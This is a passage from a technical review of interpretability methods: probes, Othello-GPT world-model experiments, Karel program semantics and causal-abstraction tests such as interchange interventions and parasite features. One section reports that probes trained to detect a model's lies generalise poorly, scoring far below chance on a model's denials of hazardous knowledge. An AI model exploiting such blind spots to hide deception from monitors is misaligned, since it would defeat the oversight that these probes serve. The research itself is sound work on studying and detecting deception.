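where $A_\ell$ is the probe's accuracy at layer $\ell$. Braun then corrects for the way differences in wording alone become easier or harder to detect with depth, using two groups of unseen questions that differ in wording. On real models, estimating this correction added more uncertainty than the original test allowed for. Including it raised the only significant p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745, and Braun detected no contamination.

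The same caution applies to small leads elsewhere. Baez and colleagues averaged over five random splits, but each test set contained only about 100 conversations, so a lead of 0.01 or 0.02 could still easily be chance.

### Probes on other kinds of lies

Deception probes still generalise poorly. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on a mixture of lies from existing datasets and tested them on four other kinds of lie told by Mistral-Small-3.1 (24 billion parameters). The table gives the AUCs for logistic regression at two depths. The last column is for a probe trained on the same kind of lie it was tested on, using activations from after the researchers asked the model whether its last response was deceptive and filled in the answer "No".

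| Lie | A fifth of the way through the layers | Two thirds of the way through | Trained on the same kind of lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading the user about itself, for example about being an AI | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a question in a harmful context | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying that it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

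An AUC of 0.13 is much worse than guessing, because the probe usually rates honest answers as more deceptive than lies. More complex probes didn't solve the problem, and neither did SAE latents from another model, Gemma-2-27B. Training on several types of lie together wasn't the best option on any of the four tests.

Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents direct fabrications and denials of hazardous knowledge in opposite ways. The wording of the responses could also explain the result. A model's claim that it doesn't know how to make something dangerous may sound much like an honest, cautious answer, while an admission that it does know may sound like the confident lies the probe was trained on.

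Moustafa and colleagues did not run a text classifier, so the high scores in the last column may not mean that the model represents each kind of lie clearly and that the probes just need the right training data. In two of the four tests, lying means denying something, so a classifier that looks for phrases such as "I don't know" might do nearly as well as the probes. The score is lowest for wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, where a lie can differ from an honest answer by a single letter.

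## Board positions and program states where the true state is known

With board games and simple programming languages, a researcher can compute the true state of the game or program at every step, train a model on text that never shows that state, and measure how much of the state a simple summary of the text reveals. The researcher can also edit the state inside the model and check the result against the rules. In most of the earlier cases, nobody could say exactly what the model had to work out or how much of it the words alone revealed.

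### Othello-GPT

The best-known example uses the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves shows which squares are full but not who owns them, because later moves may have changed a disc's colour several times.

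In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its only input was the names of the squares, such as "A4", and it learned to predict the next one. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for the same network before training.

Memorised games can't explain this. Li and colleagues picked one of Othello's four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, and the error rate was still only 0.02%. The model may still have seen many of the same boards, since different sequences of moves can lead to the same position.

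Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. The table shows the percentage of squares that the probes got wrong at the best layer. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time.

| Network | Linear probe | Small neural network as probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| Trained on about 110,000 championship games | 23.6 | 9.4 |
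| Trained on 20 million random games | 20.4 | 1.7 |

The untrained network does much better than guessing because it preserves some information about which moves were played. A more powerful probe is barely more accurate on this network, but it gets nearly every square right on the network trained on random games.

Li and colleagues tested whether the model uses its representation of the board by editing that representation. To turn a white disc black, they adjusted the activation at the latest move until the probe classified the disc as black. They repeated this at each later layer, because those layers also use information the first edit didn't change. If the altered board had ten legal moves, for example, they compared these with the model's top ten predictions and counted every wrong move and every missing one. Over 1,000 positions, the average number of errors was 2.68 without the edit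 and 0.12 with it.

"Emergent World Representations" also reports a test on 1,000 Othello boards that no legal game can reach. Editing the model's internal activations to represent these boards reduced the average number of errors in its predicted legal moves from 2.59 to 0.06. This is the paper's most impressive result because the training games could not have contained these boards, so the model must have combined information about individual squares to get the legal moves right.

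### Coding squares as "mine" or "yours"

Because the linear probes did so badly, Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board nonlinearly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that the labels were the problem. They relabelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. A linear probe for these labels was up to 99.6% accurate, while one for black and white reached 75.0%.

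Let $m$ be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let $t$ be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. A disc is black when $m \times t = 1$, so the black cases are $(m, t) = (1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, and the white cases are $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$. Any weighted sum of $m$ and $t$ has the same total over the two black cases as over the two white ones, so a linear probe can't separate them, just as word scores can't separate the true and false sentences about Paris and Tokyo. A nonlinear probe can recover the colour because it can multiply $m$ by $t$.

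Researchers could thus conclude from the same activations that the board was or was not represented linearly, depending on a choice of labels that had seemed harmless. A failed linear probe is weak evidence that a model lacks a concept, because the model's categories may differ from the researcher's. Nanda and colleagues warn of this danger.

The new labels also made editing simpler. Adding a "mine" or "yours" direction to the activation at every layer led to 0.10 errors on average, about as few as with the original method. Adding an "empty" direction erased a disc from the model's representation of the board, with 0.02 errors.

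How much of the board would a much simpler method get right? Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained classifiers on summaries of the moves that never work out which discs flip. These are their accuracies, followed by those of probes on Othello-GPT:

| Information used | Black, white or empty | Mine, yours or empty |
|---|---|---|
| The square's position and the move number | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Also whether the square was among the last four moves, and who played it | 0.66 | 0.66 |
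| Also who first placed a disc on the square, and how long ago | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Othello-GPT, linear probe | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| Othello-GPT, nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.98 |

The third summary describes the board as it would look if no disc ever changed colour. A linear probe for black and white does worse than this summary, so its score is no evidence that the model tracks flips. However, a linear probe for "mine" and "yours" does much better than the summary.

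Garg expresses the lead as a share of what the summary leaves unexplained:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe accuracy} - \text{summary accuracy}}{1 - \text{summary accuracy}}.$$

The 1 in the denominator is exact here because the moves fully determine the board. $U$ is 0.92 for the linear probe on "mine" and "yours" and 0.45 for the nonlinear probe on black and white. The 0.45 is probably too low, since Garg trained on fewer positions than Li and colleagues. The best nonlinear probe from Li and colleagues was 98.3% accurate, which would give a $U$ of about 0.9. A summary that included rough estimates of flips would lower all these values.

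### New meanings for the same commands

Comparing a trained network with an untrained one doesn't rule out the possibility that training only teaches the network to store the moves in a more orderly way, from which a nonlinear probe may then compute the board position. Jin and Rinard (2023) designed a control for this possibility in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*.

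Researchers trained a transformer with 350 million parameters on 500,000 short random programs in Karel, a teaching language whose commands steer a robot around a grid. Before each program, the text showed five starting grids and the grids the program turns them into, but never the steps in between. Given five new pairs of grids, the model wrote a correct program 92.4% of the time.

As the model wrote each command, Jin and Rinard probed its activations for the robot's position, its direction and whether it was facing an obstacle. They then assigned new meanings to the commands, worked out where the robot would have gone, and trained new probes to predict that from the same activations:

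| Command | "Flip" meaning | "Adversarial" meaning |
|---|---|---|
| turnRight | turnLeft | move |
| turnLeft | turnRight | turnRight |
| move | move | turnLeft |
| pickMarker | pickMarker | turnRight |
| putMarker | putMarker | turnLeft |

Suppose the robot faces north and the model writes "turnRight, move". The robot actually ends up one square east, facing east. Under the flip meanings, it ends up one square west, facing west. Under the adversarial meanings, it ends up one square north, facing west.

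If the activations contain only a list of commands, a probe should be able to learn any of these sets of meanings about equally well. If they contain the robot's real position, the new meanings are harder to learn. A probe can get the flip meanings by mirroring the real position, but it can't get the adversarial meanings from the real position alone. For example, adding "pickMarker" to the program leaves the real robot where it was but turns the adversarial one to face north.

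Random labels of the kind Hewitt and Liang used couldn't test whether a probe works by interpreting a list of commands. They would destroy the way commands combine, so such a probe would fail on them too.

The table gives the average accuracy over the three properties (a geometric mean, in percent):

| Probe | Real meanings | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
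| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Every probe scores higher on the real meanings than on meanings that the model never encountered, and Jin and Rinard reject the idea that the model keeps only a record. But the most powerful probe still scores 76.1% on the meanings the model never encountered, so much of its 82.3% on the real ones may come from what the probe itself learned. As in the experiments on grammar, a simpler probe scores lower, but its score is more informative about the network.

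The control also exposed a false positive early in training, when the model wrote the same program for every prompt, nine "pickMarker" commands in a row. Probes could score well then because they had so little to learn, and they did as well on the flip meanings as on the real ones.

Two features of the design may exaggerate the gap. First, "pickMarker" and "putMarker" do not move or turn the robot under the real meanings, but every command does under the adversarial ones. The adversarial path may therefore be harder to follow, even from a perfect list of commands. Second, the prompt contains the grids that the program should produce, which give more information about the robot's path under the real meanings than under the other two sets. The lead is only 1.7 to 5.9 points over the flip meanings, which avoid the first problem.

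### Many local rules

Othello-GPT seems to rely on a great many local rules, whereas a person writing an Othello program would write one rule for flipping discs and apply it along every line. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one neuron that other researchers had found. If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This rule doesn't depend on who owned B4 and C4 before the move, so it must sometimes be wrong, and other parts of the network presumably correct it.

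Singh and colleagues looked for such rules automatically. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts how strongly the neuron fires from at most four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. In layer 5, the trees' predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.7 for 913 of 2,048 neurons. When they replaced the activations of the well-predicted neurons with the trees' predictions, the model still mostly chose legal moves. Removing those neurons made it much worse at choosing legal moves.

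Singh and colleagues also switched off only the neurons for one particular pattern, such as a diagonal that makes a move to H3 legal. Where that pattern was present, the probability of the move fell by 0.057 on average, compared with 0.031 where a different pattern made the same move legal. The rules clearly matter, but the model must have other ways of finding legal moves. They cite work on circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next and don't fit their kind of rule.

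I think the later layers of Othello-GPT can be a bag of heuristics and still use a model of the board, because their rules take the state of the board as input. Some people have described Othello-GPT as a bag of heuristics as if that ruled out such a model.

The local rules are evidence against the idea that the model learned the general rule of Othello. Its design may allow few alternatives to local rules. As Nanda and colleagues point out, this transformer can't update the board one move at a time, because it has only eight layers and a game can last 60 moves.

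Beckmann and Queloz distinguish "state-of-the-world understanding", which is keeping track of changing facts, from "principled understanding", which is finding the principle behind the facts. There is good evidence that Othello-GPT has the first, but much weaker evidence that it has the second.

The model doesn't always depend on the board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, it often had the right legal moves at an earlier layer than the right board state. Late in the game, most squares are full and an empty one is more likely to be legal, so a shortcut based on which squares are empty may be enough. But editing the board still worked in the second half of the game, reducing the errors from 1.988 to 0.112, so the model seems to use both the board and a shortcut.

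### Different routes to the same state

A model that tracks the state of the world should treat two histories the same way if they lead to the same state. Vafa and other researchers turned this into a test in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). Othello players can often reach the same board by making the same moves in a different order. The same sequences of later moves are then legal after either order.

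The test was first applied to transformers trained on taxi routes, written as lists of turns. It checked whether a model treats routes to the same place alike. A model trained on random routes scored 100% when the test compared only the next turn, but 50% when it compared longer continuations. Many junctions allow the same next turns, so a model can do well on the short test without tracking its location. The street map implied by its routes can be incoherent even though almost every turn is legal.

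Othello-GPT passed when trained on random games but failed when trained on championship games. When Vafa and colleagues replaced some of the models' moves with other legal ones, the model trained on random games still produced nearly perfect games, while the other failed immediately.

The championship model's probe error was 9.4%, compared with 25.4% for an untrained network, a gap that would count as strong evidence in most papers. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) concludes that legal moves and board probes can both be near-perfect in a model that has probably memorised statistics. That slightly overstates the case, since about 5% of the championship model's top predictions were illegal. But a probe can do far better on a trained network than on an untrained one even if the trained network has no coherent model of the game.

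*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), from the same line of work, tests how a model extrapolates from a small amount of new information. One transformer learned to predict planetary orbits accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. A model that had learned Newton's mechanics should readily extend a few examples of gravitational force to new cases, but the forces this transformer predicted followed a nonsensical law.

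A model can predict a planet's orbit accurately without learning the forces involved, because Kepler's laws give the planet's future positions once the orbit's shape and period are known. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) uses this difference between predicting orbits and learning forces to frame the problem, and investigates why a model didn't learn the force even with 20 billion tokens of training data.

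The 2025 paper found that Othello models tend to extrapolate based on which next moves are legal rather than on the full board. Two different boards can have the same legal moves, so this groups positions more coarsely. A linear probe can still read the full board almost perfectly, so the result doesn't show that the board is missing. Legal moves may simply be the easiest thing to use on a new task, because the model already has to output them. Still, the result suggests that a model can have a state in its activations without applying it to a new problem.

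### Replications and variants

The finding that language models trained on Othello learn the board layout has held up well. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on the game, including Mistral, Llama-2 and Qwen2.5. They report that all seven learned the layout, with up to 99% accuracy on a test that needs no labels, and that board features were very similar across the models.

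*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) describes models that were each trained on two games at once. In one variant of Othello, a move deletes the trapped discs instead of flipping them. Directions from a probe trained on ordinary Othello could edit the model's representation of the board in this variant almost as well as directions from a probe trained on the variant itself. The model therefore seems to represent the squares in much the same way under both sets of rules.

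Another variant keeps the rules but scrambles the names of the squares. The probe directions for the two versions had a cosine similarity of about 0.03, no better than chance. After the best possible rotation, the similarity rose to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions that were also given their best rotation. Chawla and colleagues also rotated the model's activations partway through an ordinary game, and the model then predicted the right moves for the scrambled game.

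They conclude that the model learns abstract structure that doesn't depend on the names. That is true in a sense, but co-occurrence statistics have the same property. If someone renamed every word in a corpus, LSA would produce the same arrangement of vectors with different labels. The low similarity before rotation also means the model doesn't use the same direction for "this square is mine" in both versions. If learning a concept means having a single state that tracks a property across different wordings, the edits that work across different rules are better evidence.

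Othello-GPT's grasp of the rules is also less complete than the 0.01% error rate suggests. That figure counts only the model's top prediction. Cao and colleagues found that the total probability the model gives to illegal moves rises during the game and reaches 7.1% by move 58. Garg found that the top prediction was legal in 99.94% of positions overall but in 98.67% of those just after a player had to pass. The list of moves doesn't mark passes, so the model has to infer from the board that the same player moves again.

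### From boards to sentences

The edits show that Othello-GPT's predictions depend on the information the probe reads. They are convincing because the rules of Othello determine exactly which moves should become legal, so we can count the errors after an edit. Steering a language model towards pain or truth rarely has such a precise right answer. Even a successful edit is limited evidence, as discussed below. Here, a collection of local rules that read the board could pass the test as easily as one general rule.

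Natural language also lacks the exact upper limit on probe scores that Garg's calculation needs. The moves fully determine an Othello board, but nobody knows how accurately a location can be predicted from the text "Springfield". Garg therefore compares published probes on language models with classifiers that see only the text, and treats a perfect score as the limit.

Simple text-based methods do about as well as probes for some concepts but not for others. For places in New York City, short strings of letters and digits from the names gave an $R^2$ of 0.33, which is higher than Gurnee and Tegmark's probe on the smaller Llama-2 and nearly as high as their probe on the larger one. Probes that predict a user's age, gender, education or social class from a conversation were 94% to 98% accurate, but a text classifier was 92% to 98% accurate. Probes for truth that were trained on comparisons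 of numbers were 97% accurate on statements about Spanish vocabulary, while a text classifier with the same training was at chance.

Othello-GPT also had unusually favourable training. It saw 20 million random games of Othello, which has 60 possible moves, and random play reaches all sorts of positions. Human writing is more like the championship games, in which people pursue goals and follow habits, and the model trained on those games failed the test of coherence. The success with random games may therefore not carry over to language models. The failure may not carry over either, because language models see vastly more text than that model saw games.

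Text about a small invented world is a possible middle ground, because the researcher knows the true state at every sentence. Li and colleagues cite an earlier study that fine-tuned two language models on such text and found the state at least weakly encoded in their activations. The test with two histories would also work here. Two stories could move the same objects between the same boxes in a different order but leave each object in the same final box, and a model that tracks the boxes should continue both stories the same way.

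## Causal tests that random networks can pass

Causal abstraction generalizes the kind of edit used on Othello-GPT's board into a test of whether a network implements an algorithm. A network passes if changing its internal states has the same effect as changing the algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) found in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that language models with random weights can get a perfect score on such a test, even though it seems stricter than a probe.

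### Swapping one variable between two sentences

A common test case is indirect object identification. A model reads "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a drink to" and should answer "Mary". One possible algorithm calls the first name A and the second B, and its only intermediate variable is the pattern the names follow. If A is the giver, the pattern is ABAB and the algorithm answers B. If B is the giver, the pattern is ABBA and it answers A.

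To see what this algorithm predicts, we can take the pattern from another sentence and put it into the sentence about Mary and John:

| | Pattern | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John went to the store. John gave a drink to | ABBA | Mary |
| Anna and Paul sat in the park. Anna gave a book to | ABAB | Paul |
| Mary and John's sentence with Anna and Paul's pattern | ABAB | John |

The prediction is odd, since John would be giving himself a drink, but it is a useful test because the answer would still be "Mary" if the swap had no effect, and "Paul" if the swap copied the other sentence's answer.

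Making the same swap inside a network requires knowing where the network keeps the pattern. Researchers use an alignment map $\phi$, an invertible function that turns an activation into a new list of numbers of the same length. They also choose which of these numbers should stand for the pattern. The swap then goes like this:

1. Run the network on both sentences and record the activations $h_1$ and $h_2$ at one layer.
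2. Compute $\phi(h_1)$ and $\phi(h_2)$.
3. Replace the chosen numbers in $\phi(h_1)$ with those from $\phi(h_2)$.
4. Apply $\phi^{-1}$ to the mixed list, put the result back into the network's run on the first sentence, and read off the answer.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. In Sutter and colleagues' version, only the two names in the sentence count as answers, so random guessing gives an IIA of 50%.

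The usual way to find $\phi$ is distributed alignment search, which trains it on many example swaps so that the network's answers match the algorithm's. The original version restricted $\phi$ to rotations, so that each variable corresponds to a set of directions in the activations. But the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this restriction, and there is good evidence that networks represent some things nonlinearly.

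### Why an unrestricted map always succeeds

Sutter and colleagues proved that if $\phi$ can be any invertible function, then any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for the task it performs. The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as all texts can.
- Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that produces it.
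- The network is large enough to assign a separate neuron to each of the algorithm's variables, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof turns the map into a lookup table. Suppose an activation has two dimensions, and let $\phi$ turn the activation for input $n$ into the pair $(n, n)$. The first number stands for the algorithm's variable. If we replace the first number in input 1's pair with the first number from input 2's pair, we get $(2, 1)$.

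No single input produces $(2, 1)$, so $\phi^{-1}$ can send it to any activation that isn't already taken. The pair also identifies both inputs, so we can work out what the algorithm would output after the swap. We then choose an activation that makes the network produce that output, and do the same for every other pair. The network needs only distinct activations and some way to produce each output, because we choose the map to make everything else match the algorithm.

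Without a swap, the pair is still $(n, n)$, and $\phi^{-1}$ must return the original activation. The map then can't correct the network's answer, so the theorem assumes that the network solves the task.

The assumption that different inputs get different activations is easy to meet. Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers with random weights meet it with probability one if the weights and activations are exact real numbers. A network therefore does not need training to have activations that a lookup table can use.

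### High scores before any training

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it. To see what training finds, Sutter and colleagues compared rotation-like linear maps with nonlinear ones built from invertible neural networks.

The main task was hierarchical equality. A network receives four vectors and answers "true" if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. Psychologists have used versions of this task with pictures to test abstract reasoning in children and animals. The obvious algorithm compares the vectors within each pair, then compares the two results.

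A small network with three layers of 16 units learned the task almost perfectly. With linear maps, IIA for the obvious algorithm was much lower in the third layer, which suggested that the two comparisons were easier to find in the first two. With nonlinear maps, however, IIA was close to perfect in every layer.

In the best of five runs, the most complex maps also reached over 80% IIA on networks with random weights, compared with 50% for guessing. The theorem doesn't cover these networks because they don't solve the task. The maps presumably succeed because swapping numbers between two different inputs nearly always produces a new combination, and the map itself can supply the answer for that combination.

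The results for language models were more extreme. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on indirect object identification. With random weights, every size reached 100% IIA on test sentences that were not in the map's training data. After full training, only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters could do the task.

Training affected how complex the map had to be. In the largest model, a map with eight layers was nearly perfect at every checkpoint, including the randomly initialized one, although the model started learning the task only around step 3,000. Maps with one or two layers became perfect later in training. A linear map came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and its score roughly followed the model's own accuracy. A high IIA alone is therefore weak evidence of what the network has learned. Knowing the simplest map that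 achieves it gives stronger evidence.

Another experiment used networks whose algorithm was known. Let $p$, $q$ and $r$ each be true or false. These two formulas always give the same answer, but through different intermediate steps:

$$(p \text{ and } q) \text{ or } (q \text{ and } r), \qquad q \text{ and } (p \text{ or } r).$$

Sutter and colleagues trained a network so that its second layer held the intermediate values of the formula on the left. With linear maps at that layer, IIA was perfect for this formula and about 75% for the other formula. With nonlinear maps, the difference almost vanished. A nonlinear map can therefore fail to distinguish the algorithm a network uses from one it doesn't, even when researchers chose the algorithm and trained the network to use it.

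Not every algorithm was easy to match in practice. On hierarchical equality, Sutter and colleagues also tried an algorithm that keeps a complete copy of the first vector until the final step, and IIA stayed around 50% for every kind of map. A nonlinear map could fit 1,000 training swaps with over 99% accuracy, but not the full set of 1.28 million. They suspect the map was too small for the function the theorem describes. Even so, a flexible map can match many wrong algorithms, which is a more moderate worry than the theorem's.

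### Names that the map has never seen

A lookup table should fail on entries it doesn't contain. In the main experiment with Pythia, the training and test sentences differed but could share names. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names for training and testing, even complex maps failed on the random version of the largest model. On the trained version, nonlinear maps were still perfect and linear maps did reasonably well.

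This is the most encouraging result in the paper for anyone who uses causal tests, and the test is easy to adopt because it only requires splitting the data differently. But it may not show that the trained model uses the ABAB pattern. To make a random network answer "John", the map presumably has to learn how that network produces "John", and then do the same for every other name. A trained model has more general ways to handle names, and a map could use these whatever algorithm the model follows. Sutter and colleagues report this test only for the largest model. Repeating it on the trained model with 31 million parameters, which can't do the task, would show whether testing on new names is enough to reveal a false match.

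Generalisation is also central to the reply by Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. Geiger helped to develop distributed alignment search. The reply compares the theorem to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who claimed that on a loose enough definition almost any physical system carries out any computation. Geiger and colleagues mostly decline to tighten the definition to exclude such cases. They argue that even a contrived map gives researchers real control over the network, so they are willing to say that the network implements the algorithm. But they argue that not all true claims of this kind explain much.

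They illustrate this with a circuit for hierarchical equality. The obvious circuit computes whether the first pair matches ($B_1$), whether the second pair matches ($B_2$), and whether $B_1$ equals $B_2$. The alternative circuit computes $B_1$ and, directly from all four inputs, the final answer $D$. It never compares the second pair separately. But $B_2$ is true exactly when $B_1$ equals $D$, so a map can construct $B_2$ from values that the circuit does compute:

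| $B_1$ | $D$ | Constructed $B_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
| false | true | false |
| false | false | true |

The alternative circuit implements the obvious algorithm under the permissive definition, but we might not want to explain its success by saying that it represents whether the second pair matches.

Geiger and colleagues judge an explanation by whether it predicts behaviour in new cases. Suppose a child can do the task with shapes and faces. If the child does this by comparing each pair and then comparing the results, and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the child should also be able to do it with arrows. A contrived map gives no reason to expect success in new cases like this. A map that uses the network's own encoding is more likely to carry over to new inputs, which Geiger and colleagues see as a possible reason to prefer linear maps.

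This is a sensible answer, but it makes "the network implements this algorithm" a much weaker claim than it sounds. Testing whether a network has a concept requires evidence from new cases, and IIA on familiar ones can't replace it. The answer also leaves open how different the new cases must be. A map could pass a test on new names, which are a modest change, and still fail on sentences with a different structure.

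### Patching a direction that the network ignores

Restricting maps to linear ones rules out the lookup table, but linear maps can create false matches in other ways. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described one that can occur with a single direction. To patch along a direction $v$ of length 1, a researcher changes an activation $h_1$ so that its component along $v$ matches that of another activation $h_2$:

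$$h_1' = h_1 + \big(v \cdot h_2 - v \cdot h_1\big)\,v.$$

Suppose two prompts produce the activations $h_1 = (-1, 0)$ and $h_2 = (1, 0)$. Later layers don't use the first coordinate, so patching it from one prompt to the other doesn't change the output. The second coordinate could change the output, but patching it has no effect because it is zero for both prompts.

Suppose the researcher now patches along the diagonal, $v = (0.71, 0.71)$. The components of $h_1$ and $h_2$ along $v$ are −0.71 and 0.71, so the formula gives $h_1' = (0, 1)$. The second coordinate goes from 0 to 1, so the output may change as the researcher hoped. But the patch has activated a pathway that neither prompt activates, using a difference between the prompts that normally has no effect on the output.

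In GPT-2, for example, Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find a direction in one layer's neurons that seemed to encode the position of the names in indirect object identification. But earlier work had found that this layer contributed very little to the task. They argue that such directions should be common, because a transformer's MLP layers have many more neurons than outputs, which leaves many directions that later layers ignore. They don't reject patching altogether, because they also found a direction elsewhere in GPT-2 that encodes the same information and passed further checks of its role.

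Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. Nothing prevents a network's activations from varying along directions that later layers ignore, so a good representation may lie partly along them. Makelov and colleagues test for an illusion by removing the ignored part of a direction and checking whether patching along the rest still works. Wu and colleagues argue that this test can reject a direction that everyone agrees is correct.

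Their example is a small network that copies its input $x$. Its three hidden units have values $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the third unit clearly carries the signal. When the input is 1, patching in that unit's value from an input of 5 changes the output from 1 to 5. Removing the part of the direction $(0, 0, 1)$ that has no effect on the output leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and patching along this changes the output only to 1.8.

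However, the calculation depends on leaving the shortened direction at a length of about 0.45, while the patching formula requires a length of 1. If we rescale the direction to 1, patching changes the output to 5, and the correct direction passes the test. Rescaling removes the problem in this example, although Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that it would make the problem worse. Their general point about ignored directions doesn't depend on the example.

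Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP directions that Makelov and colleagues found had an IIA of 0.0% to 4.2%, although GPT-2 does the task with 91.6% accuracy. By IIA, the usual standard, the search had failed. Makelov and colleagues had instead measured how far the patch moved the model's relative preference for the two names, which can change a lot without changing the answer. Wu and colleagues report that their own studies routinely get much higher IIA, including about 85% for a reasoning task in another language model, Alpaca.

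### Joining two real but unrelated features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a false match that needs one direction that separates the inputs by some property and another that steers the output. A linear map can join the two, so that swapping the property changes the output even if the model never connects them. Neither direction has to be one that the model ignores.

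They showed this with a rule that English doesn't have. Under this rule, a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject takes a plural one:

- The man next to the counter is
- The woman next to the counter are

Pythia-1b, a billion-parameter model that handles normal agreement well, doesn't follow this rule. But it has to track gender to choose between "he" and "she", and number to choose between "is" and "are". After training an alignment map, the researchers could make the model favour a plural verb by changing the subject's gender in the new coordinates.

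Their map was only slightly more flexible than the usual rotation. It rotated the activation and then applied an invertible linear transformation to two of the resulting numbers. Pure rotations had some effect but did worse. The paper proves that a suitable linear map exists whenever the inputs are well separated and tightly grouped along one direction and a second direction reliably steers the output. A similar theorem covers pure rotations under stricter conditions.

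Addition provides a more worrying example, since nobody would propose that gender controls verb number. When a person adds 27 and 64, the ones digits sum to 11, so they carry a one to the tens. Adding 18 and 11 involves no carry. If a model stores the carry as a variable, copying its value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. A widely used benchmark had proposed this variable, but rotations could not find it in Llama-3.1-8B. The slightly more flexible map found something that produced these changes.

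To check whether the model used the two directions that the map had found, the researchers deleted them. Accuracy on two-digit addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after deleting random pairs of directions. This is good evidence that addition doesn't depend on those directions, but, as the paper acknowledges, a model can have backup mechanisms. The more persuasive result is that the same information about carrying could be linked to changes in the answer other than 10, because no sensible method of addition would use the carry that way.

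*Parasite Features* also detects such cases by moving prompts to many points in the two-dimensional space found with the map and recording how the output changes. For ordinary number agreement, singular and plural prompts already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. For the gender rule and the carry, the prompts differed along one diagonal while the output changed along the other.

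Wu and colleagues' defence doesn't help much here, because the model may use both directions for other purposes. It is hard to decide whether the two are unrelated in the task at hand. The paper doesn't formally define "unrelated", though the answer is obvious enough for gender and verb number. Finding a parasite also doesn't show that the proposed variable is absent. Llama might store the carry nonlinearly, in which case the rotation missed it and the variable found by the more flexible map was false.

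### Limits and baselines for causal tests

Alignment maps involve the same trade-off as probes, since a weak map can miss a variable and a strong one can do the task itself. Sutter and colleagues point out this parallel and note that researchers never agreed on how to resolve the dispute over probe strength. They advise using linear maps when researchers have reason to think the feature is linear, and otherwise weighing the map's complexity against its accuracy.

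This means reporting IIA for several kinds of map, starting with the simplest, on both trained and random networks. The significance test from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* could use IIA as its score. If the trained network and every random one reached 100%, as Pythia might with a complex map, the p-value would be 1. With a linear map, or with new names, the trained network would probably do much better than the random ones.

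However, beating random networks doesn't rule out a parasite feature. A trained model may separate men from women and singular from plural much more cleanly than a random one, which would make these two distinctions easier to join. The false gender rule is a better control for this, and it works like a control task for probes. If a certain kind of map can make a model follow a rule that it clearly doesn't use, then a high IIA with the same kind of map is only weak evidence that the model uses a more plausible rule.

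How researchers find a direction also matters. Distributed alignment search trains the map to produce the desired change in the output, so training will select any pathway that produces it. The probes behind the Othello edits were trained only to predict the board state. A probe's direction could still change an unrelated output by coincidence, though it wasn't trained to do so.
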